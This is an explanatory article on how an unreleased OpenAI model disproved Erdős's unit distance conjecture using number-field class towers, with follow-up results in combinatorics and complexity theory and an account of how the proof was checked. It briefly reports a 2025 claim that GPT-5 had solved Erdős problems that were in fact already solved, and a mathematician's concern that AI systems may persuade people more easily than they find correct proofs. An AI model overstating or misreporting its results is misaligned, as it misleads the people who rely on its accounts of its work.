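|y₁|^q + … + |y_d|^q ≤ T^q · d.

This allows a few very large coordinates if most of the others are small. The sum of two such elements satisfies the same inequality with 2^(1/q)·T in place of T, and a large T makes this loss unimportant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a product satisfies the inequality with q/2 and T² in place of q and T. By a volume estimate that ignores the discriminant, there are fewer possible products than pairs by a factor of about 2√(π/q) per dimension, and a small enough q makes this factor as large as necessary. Huang notes that these proofs need less number theory than the others, although counting the lattice points in such a region takes more work.

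### Better exponents and related conjectures

The first improvement came a day later, on 28 May. *A Checked Improvement of the Numerical Constant in Section 5* (Althoefer, 2026), written with GPT-5.5 Thinking, lowered the exponent to 1.999281 by estimating the regulator and the product set more carefully for the same set A.

In October, Zhang, Zeng and Wang (2026) made a much larger improvement, to 1.95835, in *Ideal-Smooth Sets and an Explicit Upper Bound for the Real Sum-Product Exponent*. Their saving is about 48,000 times as large as the original one. They reintroduced small primes, which the original authors had expected an optimised construction to use. Besides units, their multiplicative factor contains elements divisible only by certain small prime ideals, each to a limited power. The additive factor contains no multiples of those ideals, which prevents the two factors from producing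 the same element in many ways. Their fields also have root discriminants below 84.4, about a tenth of the earlier bound. These fields aren't totally real, but one real embedding is enough to map the set into the real numbers.

The best exponent that holds for all finite sets of real numbers therefore lies between 1.3366 and 1.95835.

Erdős had also conjectured that for every k, a set A has nearly |A|^k different sums of k members or nearly |A|^k different products of k members. Bloom and colleagues show that for large k this fails by a wide margin for real numbers, and that the set of units G is already a counterexample. G has about Y members per dimension, and it has at most about ke^Y k-fold sums and at most about ke^Y k-fold products per dimension. With Y = log k, that bound is k², so the exponent is at most about 2 log k/log log k instead of k. In June, *More sum-product type counterexamples*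 (2026) adapted the original construction to sets of the form AA + A, where many experts had also expected an exponent close to 2.

### Whole numbers

The sum-product conjecture remains open for whole numbers. The counterexample uses fields whose degree grows in proportion to log |A|, while the whole numbers belong to the rationals, a field of degree 1. The only units among the whole numbers are 1 and −1, so G would have just two members.

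A fixed field of higher degree doesn't help either. Lemley and Chew (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, prove that in any one number field, sets built from a box of integers and a box of units satisfy the conjecture, whatever the relative sizes of the two boxes. If |AA| is smaller than |A|² by a fixed power of |A| for such sets, then nearly all pairs of elements have different sums, so |A + A| is close to its maximum of |A|²/2.

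The reason is the same as for powers of 2. When d is fixed, G has only about Y^(d−1) members, so a power saving on products requires Y to be as large as some power of |A|. The sizes of the units then range from e^(−Y) to e^Y, and in most sums one term is far larger than the other. Two such sums can be equal only if their larger terms are nearly equal, which rarely happens for different pairs.

This theorem excludes one kind of counterexample but doesn't prove the conjecture for whole numbers, where sets of a completely different form might still be counterexamples. Lemley and Chew also leave open the case where the field may change with the set but its degree stays bounded.

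Taking remainders modulo a prime p that splits completely in the field turns the real counterexample into whole numbers. Each integer of the field has a remainder from 0 to p − 1, and taking remainders preserves addition and multiplication modulo p. If p is large enough, different members of A have different remainders. Bloom and colleagues use this to obtain counterexamples modulo every sufficiently large prime, with between p^c and p^(1/2) members. But the sums and products match only up to multiples of p, so the same remainders can have many more distinct sums and products as ordinary whole numbers.

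Before May 2026, mathematicians could state a single conjecture for both whole numbers and real numbers. *Products of translates* (November 2026) calls the distinction between them "now essential". The exponent for real numbers is at most 1.95835, while the exponent for whole numbers is 2 if the conjecture is true for them. Nobody has yet proved that the two exponents differ.

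## Other consequences and where the method stops

Morrison notes that the new point sets also disprove a stronger conjecture, made by Erdős and Falconer in 1997. They considered sets of n points in which every point has at least k others at the same distance from it, where that distance may vary from point to point, and predicted that k is at most n^(o(1)). The new sets contradict this because their points have on average more than n^c neighbours at distance 1, for some fixed c > 0.

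The conjecture is about every point, and deleting points turns a lower bound for the average point into one for every point. Suppose n points have at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, and we keep deleting points that have fewer than n^δ neighbours at distance 1. Each deletion removes fewer than n^δ unit distances, so even n deletions would remove fewer than n^(1+δ). The process therefore stops with some points left, and each of them has at least n^δ others at distance 1.

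Other questions needed new constructions, which mathematicians began to find within two weeks.

### A polynomial with few values

The sum-product problem treats addition and multiplication separately. In a related problem, a polynomial f(x, y) combines them, and the goal is to find how few values it can take when x and y both range over a set of n numbers. *A survey of Elekes-Rónyai-type problems* (2016) traces this problem to György Elekes, who expected most polynomials to take many values.

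There are two kinds of exception. The polynomial x + y takes only 2n − 1 values on the numbers from 1 to n, and xy takes only 2n − 1 values on n successive powers of 2. More generally, a polynomial is special if it has the form g(u(x) + v(y)) or g(u(x)v(y)), where g, u and v are polynomials in one variable. Elekes and Lajos Rónyai proved in 2000 that for every other polynomial the number of values grows faster than n. Elekes conjectured that this number is always nearly n², meaning at least a constant times n^(2−ε) for every positive ε. The best proved lower bound, by Solymosi and Zahl, is of order n^(3/2).

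Pohoata (2026), in *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem*, disproved Elekes's conjecture with the polynomial

f(x, y) = x + y + (x − y)².

For some fixed c > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets A of real numbers on which f takes at most |A|^(2−c) values. This f has neither of the special forms, g(u(x) + v(y)) and g(u(x)v(y)). In the first form, g would have to be quadratic and u and v linear, so the linear part of f would be a multiple of x − y, but it is x + y. In the second, the quadratic part of f would be a multiple of xy, which it is not.

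The proof uses a modified polynomial, Q(x + y) + (x − y)², where Q is a product of different odd primes. If Q = 15, for example, the first term is divisible by 15, so the value leaves the same remainder as the square (x − y)². Squares leave only the remainders 0, 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 on division by 15, so nine of the fifteen remainders never occur. In general, each prime p in Q allows only (p + 1)/2 of its p remainders, slightly more than half. Dividing every number in the set by Q gives a new set on which the values of f are the earlier values divided by Q², so the number of values stays the same.

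With whole numbers up to N, this saves no more than Erdős's grid gains, because Q can't be much larger than N and so has only about log N/log log N prime factors. Pohoata instead fixes Q and uses totally real fields of growing degree d in which all of Q's primes split completely. Each prime then gives d separate conditions, one for each prime ideal above it. If ρ is the product of (p + 1)/(2p) over the primes p dividing Q, the values can take only a fraction ρ^d of the possible remainders.

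The set consists of all n integers of the field whose coordinates are at most some fixed X. If the root discriminants are at most D, the modified polynomial takes at most

(13Dρ)^d · n²

values. Each prime multiplies ρ by at most 2/3, so enough primes make 13Dρ less than 1. Since n is at most (2X + 1)^d, the saving is then a fixed power of n. In the companion paper's tower, where D is 255,255, 22 sufficiently large split primes are enough.

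A high power of a single prime can't replace the many primes here, although it did in the companion paper's unit distance proof. About half of the remainders modulo 101 are squares, and the share stays about half modulo 101^k for every k. Pohoata therefore needs the infinitely many split primes that the theorem of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna provides.

Pohoata calls adding more primes "horizontal amplification" and increasing the degree "vertical amplification". On his blog, What's new, Terence Tao uses these terms to compare the unit distance constructions. He describes Erdős's grid as purely horizontal and OpenAI's construction as purely vertical, while the simpler construction with many square roots lets both the number of primes and the degree grow.

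### Repeated distances in every large subset

A set can have many unit distances even if large parts of it have none. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances*, by Lee, Pohoata and Zhu, rules this out for a suitable construction. For some fixed δ > 0 and every n, there is a set of n points such that in every subset A of at least two points, some distance occurs at least

c|A|²/n^(1−δ)

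times, where c is a positive constant and each pair counts in both directions. The distance may depend on the subset. In a square grid of n points, the pigeonhole principle alone gives about |A|²/n, because there are fewer than 2n different distances. In June, Croot, Mao, Pohoata, Sheffer and Yip had improved this by the usual factor of n^(c/log log n), and the new sets improve it by a fixed power.

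Solutions to two old problems follow almost immediately. Suppose that A contains no isosceles triangle, where three equally spaced points on a line also count as an isosceles triangle. Then no point of A is the same distance from two others, so each distance occurs at most |A| times. The theorem gives |A| ≥ c|A|²/n^(1−δ), so A has at most about n^(1−δ) points. This confirms a conjecture that Erdős published in 1980.

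If instead all distances in A are different, each occurs twice, once in each direction. Then |A|² is at most about n^(1−δ), so A has at most about n^(1/2−δ/2) points. Conlon, Fox and colleagues had asked whether every set of n points contains n^(1/2−o(1)) points without a repeated distance, and this bound shows that the answer is no. Any n points on a line, however, contain n^(1−o(1)) points without an isosceles triangle, and on the order of √n points without a repeated distance.

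The proof uses split primes but no ideal classes. Consider 5 and the square grid. Since 2² leaves remainder −1 on division by 5,

x² + y² and (x + 2y)(x − 2y)

leave the same remainder. Sort the points of A by the remainder of x + 2y. There are five groups, so at least a fifth of all ordered pairs lie within a group, whatever A is, and their squared distances are divisible by 5. Sorting by x − 2y gives another fifth, mostly different pairs. So about two fifths of the squared distances are divisible by 5, when one would expect one fifth.

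With k such primes, whose product is Q, the share is about 2^k/Q. In a field of degree d where they all split completely, it is about (2^k/Q)^d. But if the whole set has n points, there are only about n/Q^d possible squared distances divisible by Q. Dividing the number of pairs by the number of possible values, some squared distance must occur about

2^(kd) · |A|²/n

times, and Q cancels. The field causes a further loss of at most some B^d, where B doesn't depend on k, so a large enough k outweighs it. (The calculation needs A to have more than about Q^d points, but for smaller subsets the theorem is trivial.) Lee had first found the result on repeated distances with ChatGPT, independently of the other two.

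*One Arithmetic Gadget, Two Problems* (Solymosi, 2026) combines the unit distance and sum-product constructions in a single set. For every ε between 0 and 1, there are arbitrarily large sets A of complex numbers with at most |A|^(1+ε) sums, at most |A|^(2−cε) products and at least |A|^(1+cε) unit distances. Solymosi takes a patch of the lattice from the companion paper, shifts it by a suitable whole number, and rotates the shifted patch by each of many unit vectors. The rotated copies keep their unit distances. There are few products because multiplying two of the unit vectors adds their exponents. If the exponents at each prime ideal range from 0 to m, two vectors have (m + 1)² possible pairs of exponents there but only 2m + 1 possible sums.

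Solymosi shows that the unit vectors selected for the new set need a number of basic vectors proportional to log n. Up to a constant factor, this is as few as permitted by the theorem, described earlier, about arrangements whose unit vectors are products of at most c·log n basic ones.

By November the method had been used in harmonic analysis. *Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces* (2026) uses totally real fields with bounded root discriminants to build counterexamples to a proposed bound on how strongly waves can concentrate.

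### Finding the furthest pair of points

Two of the follow-ups are in theoretical computer science. One concerns finding the two points furthest apart among n points in d dimensions. Comparing all pairs takes on the order of n² steps. The best algorithms for a fixed dimension take about n^(2−c/d) steps for some constant c, so their advantage disappears as d grows. By contrast, algorithms can find the closest pair in nearly linear time in any fixed dimension.

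Saha, Xu and Ye (2026) proved in *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH* that this loss is essentially unavoidable, assuming the standard Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis. Two lists of zeros and ones are orthogonal if they never both have a 1 in the same position. The hypothesis is that for every δ > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm can decide in O(n^(2−δ)) steps whether two sets of n lists, each of length c·log n, contain an orthogonal pair. It follows from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which is roughly that no algorithm for satisfying logical formulas is much faster than trying every assignment.

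Under either hypothesis, finding the furthest pair takes n^(2−o(1)) steps whenever the dimension tends to infinity with n, however slowly, provided the dimension is easy to compute. In *On the Difference Between Closest, Furthest, and Orthogonal Pairs* (2017), Williams had proved this for dimensions that grow faster than (log log n)². Chen later lowered the dimension to 2^(C·log* n) for a constant C, where log* n is the number of times the logarithm must be applied to n, repeatedly, to get down to 1. This grows extremely slowly, but the result still left out dimensions that grow even more slowly.

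The proofs turn long lists of bits into short lists of whole numbers. They cut each list into L blocks of b bits and replace each block with a fixed number of whole numbers, so the new dimension is proportional to L. One way is to choose b different primes larger than L and encode a block as the number whose remainders modulo these primes are its bits. With the primes 3, 5 and 7, for example, the bits 1, 0, 1 become 85.

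Multiplying two such numbers multiplies the corresponding bits. If we add the products over all L blocks, the remainder modulo the j-th prime counts the blocks in which both lists have a 1 in position j. The lists are orthogonal exactly when all these remainders are 0. But the product of b different primes is at least about b^b, so the integers are too large unless L grows faster than log b.

Erdős's grid has the same difficulty, since it too runs out of small primes. Saha and colleagues solve it in the same way as OpenAI's model, by using many prime ideals above a fixed number of primes, in a field whose degree is proportional to b. For each block of bits, the field contains an element that has absolute value 1 under every embedding and whose factorisation into prime ideals records the bits. Converting these elements back into whole numbers gives numbers of size at most

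e^(C·b·√L·log L).

Since bL is proportional to log n, the exponent is proportional to log n · (log L)/√L. The factor (log L)/√L tends to zero as L grows, so the reduction produces only n^(o(1)) geometric problems, each in a dimension proportional to L. A much faster algorithm for these problems would contradict the hypothesis.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the first version of this proof. The prompt included OpenAI's proof and Chen's paper, with instructions to use OpenAI's proof to improve Chen's paper, and the model needed several further rounds. Saha and colleagues then edited the proof and used the AI system Aristotle to formalise its central lemma in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step. The formalisation assumes three standard results from number theory.

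### Deciding whether a point is on a line

The other result is about communication. Alice knows a line y = ax + b, Bob knows a point (x, y), and they want to find out whether the point lies on the line while exchanging as few bits as possible.

Random choices can greatly reduce the communication such tasks need. To decide with certainty whether two strings of n bits are equal, the players need to exchange n + 1 bits. If they may err occasionally, they can compare short random fingerprints of the strings, and the number of bits they exchange doesn't depend on n. Most known problems that randomised players can solve with a constant amount of communication reduce to a few equality tests of this kind, which raised the question of whether randomness helps much in any other way.

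Goh and Hatami (2026), in *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals*, constructed sets of 2^n lines and 2^n points for which players using randomness need to exchange only a constant number of bits. Without randomness, the players need a number of equality tests proportional to n, even if each test counts as only one unit of communication. This is the largest possible gap. The largest gap known before was between a constant and √n.

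Their lines and points have coordinates in a totally real field of degree d. The coordinates are integers of the field, and for some large constant C, a and x have absolute value at most √C under every embedding, while b and y have absolute value at most C. The point (x, y) lies on the line y = ax + b when z = ax + b − y is 0. To test this, Alice and Bob choose one of the d embeddings at random and exchange rounded values of their numbers under it.

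If z isn't 0, the product of its d values has absolute value at least 1, as for every nonzero integer of the field. No value exceeds 3C in size, so they can't nearly all be small: at least a share

log 2/log(6C)

of them must have absolute value at least ½. For C = 1,000 this is about 8%. The players therefore detect a nonzero z with a fixed probability, and repeating the test a fixed number of times makes an error unlikely, whatever the degree.

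The lower bound on equality tests only requires many incidences. The arrangement's incidence exponent comes arbitrarily close to 4/3, the upper limit in the Szemerédi–Trotter theorem. An ordinary grid of whole numbers also reaches 4/3, but its randomised complexity grows like log n. The construction needs bounded root discriminants, as in the sum-product counterexample, but no split primes.

### Distinct distances

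In the results that use split primes, each prime contributes a factor of about 2 in every dimension, so a fixed number of primes can outweigh the losses from the discriminant. Two related problems of Erdős lack such a factor, a difficulty that Will Sawin explains in the paper by Alon and colleagues.

In the distinct distances problem, the square grid produces few distances because sums of two squares are scarce. A prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 can't appear to an odd power in the factorization of such a sum. The prime 3 alone excludes 3, 6, 12, 15 and so on, a quarter of all whole numbers.

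A number field version would use a CM field K over a totally real field F of degree d. Let Δ_K and Δ_F be the absolute values of their discriminants. The integers of K whose coordinates have absolute value at most R number about

(πR²)^d/√Δ_K.

Their squared distances are integers of F that lie between 0 and 4R² under every embedding, and there are about

(4R²)^d/√Δ_F

of those. So there are more candidate distances than points, by a factor of (4/π)^d · √(Δ_K/Δ_F). Since Δ_K is at least Δ_F², this factor is at least (4√r/π)^d, where r is the root discriminant of F.

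To reduce the number of distances, the construction needs prime ideals P of F that stay prime in K, because no squared length contains such a P to an odd power. Each such P reduces the number of candidates by a factor of 1 + 1/NP, where NP is the norm of P. This factor is 4/3 for the prime 3 in the example above, but barely more than 1 for large norms.

Even in the best case, where every prime below some limit k splits completely in F and all its factors stay prime in K, the number of distances falls by a factor per dimension that grows only like log k. This factor is about 5 for the 25 primes below 100 and about 15 for the primes below a million. By contrast, in the unit distance problem, 25 split primes with exponent 1 provide 2^25, or about 33.5 million, choices per dimension.

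Making so many small primes split also makes the root discriminant very large. In the companion paper's kind of tower, the Golod–Shafarevich criterion requires 14 ramified primes to force 25 others to split. If the 25 are the primes below 100, the ramified ones must all be larger than 100. They then contribute at least 101^7, about 10^14, to the root discriminant, so the gain per dimension would have to exceed 13 million, but it is only 5. A larger k makes the gap worse, because the root discriminant grows exponentially in about √(k/log k). The infinitely many split primes of Hajir and colleagues don't help either, since they soon become too large to contribute much.

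There is also little left to gain in the plane. A fixed saving in every dimension would give sets with only n^(1−c) distinct distances, which Guth and Katz's theorem rules out. The remaining gap, a factor of order √(log n), was still open in October 2026, when *Quadratic distances in even dimensions over prime fields* (Pham, Shen and colleagues, 2026) and *On Densities in the Erdős-Falconer Distance Problems over the Integers* (2026) both cited Guth and Katz's bound as the best known.

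In three dimensions, a cubic grid of N points has on the order of N^(2/3) distinct distances. Until this year the best lower bound was about N^(3/5), which left room for a construction with far fewer. In August, *The Erdős distinct distances problem in ℝ³* (Tidor, Yu and Zakharov, 2026) proved that every set of N points has at least N^(2/3−o(1)) distinct distances. So no lattice from a number field can improve on the cubic grid by a fixed power of N.

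Their proof extends the approach of Guth and Katz, which starts from the fact that two pairs of points have the same distance exactly when some rigid motion carries one pair to the other. A rigid motion of the plane takes three numbers to describe, so these motions form a three-dimensional space, and the ones that carry a given point p to a given point q form a line in it. In ordinary space a rigid motion takes six numbers, and the lines become three-dimensional flats, whose intersections are much harder to count.

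### Unit distances in three dimensions

No such theorem rules out a better construction for unit distances in space, but the same small factors limit the number field method. The starting point is again a cubic grid. A grid of 100 × 100 × 100 points has about 500 billion pairs, and its squared distances are whole numbers no larger than 3 · 99² = 29,403. Some distance must therefore occur at least 17 million times. For n points, the same argument gives on the order of n^(4/3) unit distances once the grid is rescaled to make the most common distance 1.

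Choosing the distance carefully improves this only slightly. The number of ways to write m as a sum of three squares is, up to a bounded factor, √m times a product over primes. Each odd prime p that doesn't divide m contributes 1/(1 − 1/p) or 1/(1 + 1/p), depending on whether p splits in a quadratic field determined by m. The product can be as large as about log log m, which gives n^(4/3) · log log n unit distances.

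In Sawin's generalisation, the coordinates are integers of a totally real field F of degree d, and a quadratic form in three variables gives the squared length. The product over primes becomes a product over the prime ideals of F. The construction beats n^(4/3) only if this product exceeds a quantity that contains √Δ_F and the discriminant of the quadratic form, and so grows exponentially with d. Each split prime ideal contributes a factor of only about 1 + 1/NP, as in the distinct distances problem. The situation is slightly worse than in that problem because the prime ideals that don't split reduce the product.

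This obstacle also appears to remain. In August, Tidor and colleagues listed several problems for which mathematicians had expected the integer lattice to be essentially optimal, including unit distances in two and three dimensions. They named only the planar unit distance problem and the sum-product problem as cases where other lattices do better by a fixed power.

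## How the model found the proof and how it was checked

OpenAI was testing a new, unreleased reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems, including this one, and had no project on unit distances. Lijie Chen, an OpenAI researcher, ran the model. OpenAI stresses that the model worked without a separate program to search through proof strategies.

### The run

An AI system wrote the prompt, which OpenAI prints in full. It asks for a proof or a disproof of the stronger form of the conjecture and gives no hint which is possible. The last paragraph rules out partial results, such as an upper bound with an exponent slightly below 4/3. (OpenAI adds that any such bound would in fact be a major advance.)

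People at OpenAI examined the model's answer carefully only after an AI grading system had indicated high confidence that it was correct. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then refined the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

OpenAI's paper reproduces the model's final answer word for word, as it stood before any grading or rewriting. The answer takes up about three pages. OpenAI did not release the original chain of thought, so Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* is only partly right when it reports that OpenAI didn't release the model's original output.

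"One shot" means that a single response contained the whole proof, not that it was the first attempt or that every attempt succeeds. After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computation. Understanding AI reads the resulting chart as showing that the internal model succeeds only half of the time, even with the largest budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. That is still a high rate for a problem that had been open for eighty years. Five independent runs at that rate would produce at least one proof about 97% of the time, so the disproof wasn't a lucky accident. But a person or a grading system still has to tell the correct answers from the others.

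In its announcement, OpenAI didn't name the model or give the number of problems in the collection, the results on the other problems, or the cost of a run. Terence Tao made a similar complaint about AI results in mathematics generally in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. According to the summary in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), he said that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the computing cost. He also said it is unclear how much mathematicians guided the model and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

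OpenAI published the prompt to address the question of whether the model had been guided. The model had no existing solution to copy because nobody had solved the problem, but the class field towers and the pigeonhole argument were both known. Based on the chain of thought, Victor Wang, one of the companion paper's nine authors, thinks the model probably used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

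The missing number of failures matters because success rates on Erdős problems are low where researchers do publish them. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a proof-search agent, run by Tsoukalas and colleagues, that resolved nine of 353 statements taken from Erdős problems. In their own test of five AI systems on 68 problems still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and the other four systems solved none. Both tests required formal proofs in Lean, which are harder to write than proofs for a human reader, and Bloom chose the 68 problems for their difficulty. These rates therefore don't estimate the internal model's success rate on its collection, but they do show that a system can solve a few Erdős problems and fail on nearly all the others it tries.

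### False starts

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is 125 pages long. At the start, the model checked whether the known upper bound of n^(4/3) already proves the conjecture, since the constant C in the conjectured bound can be as large as one likes. It doesn't, because C/log log n eventually falls below 1/3 for every C. Adding isolated points to Erdős's grid doesn't help disprove the conjecture, since it raises n without adding any unit distances.

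The model then tried constructions, starting with the sums of d unit vectors in general directions. By the second page it had reached a useful question, whether a group with few generators can contain many unit vectors, each a combination of the generators with small coefficients. The square grid is one such group, with two generators.

Several natural candidates failed this test:

- The m-th roots of unity are m unit vectors, but the group they generate needs almost as many generators. The model estimated that each of n points would have at most about log n · log log log n neighbours.
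- All powers of (3 + 4i)/5 are unit vectors. Clearing their denominators leads back to the Gaussian integers, where a single prime supplies few directions.
- Some algebraic integers have absolute value 1 under one embedding without being roots of unity. Their powers are also unit vectors, but they grow exponentially under another embedding, so a window contains only a few of them.

In between, the model looked for a proof of the conjecture. It considered crossing numbers, Fourier analysis, the rigidity of frameworks and the Guth-Katz theorem, and found that none gave anything close to the conjectured bound.

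The model came to number fields while thinking about upper bounds. Each unit distance in a finite arrangement gives a polynomial equation in the coordinates, with rational coefficients. If these equations have a real solution, they also have one in algebraic numbers, so one can assume that the best arrangements lie in a number field. This is little use for proving an upper bound, because the degree of the field might be exponential in n or worse. On page 6 the model wrote that "Number fields deserve a closer look," because the enormous degree might instead be a source of counterexamples.

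### An early near miss

The model had most of the final idea within three pages. It supposed that a prime p splits completely in a CM field of degree 2g. The g pairs of prime ideals then give 2^g choices, and the construction uses about p^g points. With p = 2 this would produce about n² unit distances, which contradicts the known upper bound, so the model concluded that it had overlooked a large factor. It thought this factor might come from the discriminant and considered "a tower with bounded root discriminant and a fixed prime splitting completely".

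The proof eventually uses this. But at this stage the model guessed that the gain might still be smaller than any fixed power of n. It had no ready-made theorem to apply and turned to other ideas.

One of these was to take the unit vectors from the units of a field. The construction starts with a totally real field F of degree m and adjoins a square root that is imaginary under exactly one embedding of F. The resulting field K has degree d = 2m and contains m − 1 independent units with absolute value 1 under its complex embedding, which maps them to unit vectors in the plane.

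If these units were small enough under the other embeddings, each point in a set of about d^d points would have about e^(d log log d) neighbours on average. The stronger form of the conjecture allows only e^(Cd), while the proven bound of n^(4/3) allows about e^((d/3) log d). The estimate therefore exceeded the conjectured bound but not the proven one. The model rechecked the calculation and found no mistake, but it couldn't show that suitable fields with small enough units exist. It concluded that the idea was a stress test and not a solution.

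But completing this construction would have fully answered the prompt, which asked only about the stronger form of the conjecture. The paper on Anthropic's website described earlier disproves that form with a similar kind of field, and its excess in the exponent is of the same order as the model's estimate.

### The turning point and the completed proof

Arul Shankar, a number theorist and another author of the companion paper, places the crucial idea in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that". He writes that the model went through ideas quickly before that paragraph and worked its way to the proof quite methodically after it. He also notes that a significant majority of the model's thoughts are attempts to find a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. He thinks this reflects some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition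 to attempt constructions.

The model had written out a complete proof by page 89, and it then went through the same argument several more times. This proof used towers of 2-power degree over a real quadratic field, while the final answer used cubic fields. In much of the rechecking, the model looked for known theorems that the construction might violate.

One candidate was Kronecker's theorem that an algebraic integer with absolute value 1 under every embedding must be a root of unity. But the theorem doesn't apply to the special vectors, because they have denominators and so aren't algebraic integers. The model gave the example of 2x² + 3x + 2, whose two roots have absolute value 1 but aren't roots of unity.

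A more serious worry was that so much splitting might push the class number as high as the number of choices of ideals, which would cancel the whole gain. The model answered that a split prime creates many ideals but not necessarily many classes. A prime p enters the relevant estimates with a weight of about log(p/(p − 1)), which is tiny when p is huge, and the proof can use arbitrarily large primes. Larger primes also make δ smaller, so the construction stays within the bound of n^(4/3).

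The remaining difficulty concerned the prime 2. In a tower of 2-power degree, a field can stop being totally real, and number theorists use two versions of the class group depending on whether they allow this. The model worked out which version the proof needed. To be safe, it also weakened its bound on the number of relations from d plus a constant to 2d plus a constant, where d is the number of generators.

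On page 119 the model wrote "Try changing the tower prime instead," which avoided the issue because it doesn't arise in a 3-power tower. In the last pages the model redid the argument with cubic fields, and this became the final answer. The choice of 3-power towers, which had puzzled Alon and colleagues, was therefore a late simplification of a proof that already worked.

### What a rewritten record can establish

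OpenAI describes the published text as a rewritten summary. Its ending closely matches the model's verbatim answer. Both force about d²/100 primes to split and reach the same formula for δ. The earlier pages can't be checked this way, so a reader can't tell how long the model spent on each idea, what the rewriting left out, or whether the remarks of doubt and alarm are in the model's original words.

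This also affects the observation about counterexamples, since an editor who knew that the model had disproved the conjecture might have kept more of the passages that led to the disproof. The lines that Alon and colleagues quote from the chain of thought match the published version, so Shankar was probably reading the same text. In the companion paper, Timothy Gowers also suggests that a lot more thought may lie behind each step the model writes down. The record is good evidence of which mathematical ideas the model tried and roughly in what order, but weaker evidence of how it chose among them.

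### Checking by mathematicians

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that the listing only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, and Weil deleted the post. After that, few mathematicians would have accepted another claim about an Erdős problem on OpenAI's word alone. This is probably one reason why the company sought outside checks before announcing the unit distance result, and Bloom was among the people it consulted.

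Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result at OpenAI. They then asked Daniel Litt to read it, because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction of infinite class field towers. Litt writes in the companion paper that he quickly convinced himself the solution was correct. He spent much of the following weekend looking for improvements and variants. The companion paper lists 9 May as the access date for Bloom's web page on the problem, so work on the text had begun at least eleven days before the announcement.

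Gowers, one of the nine authors, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, so the verification rests mainly on the number theorists in the group. Wang found the process relatively smooth because the simplified argument takes only a few pages and requires one or two semesters of graduate algebraic number theory. He suspects people would have been less willing to spend time on the details of a somewhat longer proof. Bloom describes the model's original proof as completely valid.

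Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, warns against generalising from this case. The announcement doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong, and she expects it will often be easier for them to convince people than to find a correct argument. That is a good reason not to rely on the grading system's confidence or even a quick human reading.

The unit distance proof has better support than either. Alon and colleagues wrote their own version using different towers and a single split prime, and Sawin and Tao have since given other variants. An error in the model's treatment of cubic fields, for example, wouldn't affect these versions.

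OpenAI published the paper on its own website, so this reading took the place of journal peer review at the time of the announcement. It also exposed a problem with how the work credits earlier research. The model's original answer names several standard theorems but cites no papers. OpenAI added references while editing, but Wood writes that the paper still doesn't properly credit a history of closely related ideas.

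### The statement in Lean

With a formal proof in Lean, nobody would have to trust a reader's judgement about the individual steps. Kim Morrison submitted the theorem as a challenge to a public list of problems on the Lean website. Morrison's formal statement is that there is a real number δ > 0 such that, for every whole number N, some set of n ≥ N points in the plane has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. This is the full theorem from OpenAI's paper, with one fixed δ, and not just the negative answer the prompt asked for.

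Someone still has to check that such a statement means what it should. Morrison notes that the distance here is the ordinary Euclidean one. If it were the larger of the two coordinate differences, the theorem would be trivially true.

The submitted file has Lean's placeholder "sorry" where the proof should be, and on 12 June 2026 the website still listed the problem as not yet solved. A formal proof has to include everything the argument relies on, such as the theorems of Shafarevich and Golod–Shafarevich on infinite towers. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that Lean's mathematical library may lack such standard results, and that formalising them can then take more work than formalising the new argument.

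The stronger form of the conjecture was easier to disprove. Levent Alpöge's short disproof needs no infinite towers, and a computer has already checked a version of it. That version answers the question in the prompt independently of the model's proof.

### Other models

Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. Understanding AI stresses that this model was already generally available. GPT-5.5 can't have learned the proof in training, because its training ended before the proof was public. The hint still made the task easier than the original one, in which OpenAI's original model had no help deciding whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

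The other attempt at rediscovery, Stellar Colosseum's in September, ran without internet access. That matters as much as the training date, because a model with web access could look up the construction.

Solving this problem is no longer evidence that a model trained after May 2026 could have discovered the proof, because the proof may be in its training data. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid this by testing only problems that are still open. Their systems also work offline, with a library of mathematics papers that ends in 2022.

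## Why mathematicians had missed it and how they judged it

Several number theorists found the proof natural. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Daniel Litt calls it "quite clever and natural", and Arul Shankar considers it a very "human" proof. That makes the eighty-year delay harder to explain, because probably everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and infinite class field towers had been available since 1964.

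### Four conditions in one person

Thomas Bloom's explanation is that a good mathematician had to meet four unlikely conditions at once:

1. spend significant time on the problem in the first place;
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős kept repeating that he believed it;
3. expect enough from extending Erdős's grid to other number fields to spend a lot of time on it;
4. know enough class field theory to see that existing theorems provide the necessary towers.

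If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four. But mathematicians who met the first were less likely to meet the fourth. The people who knew the problem best were combinatorialists, who rarely need class field towers. Among the number theorists who wrote the companion paper, Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never come across the problem, and Litt knew little more than its statement.

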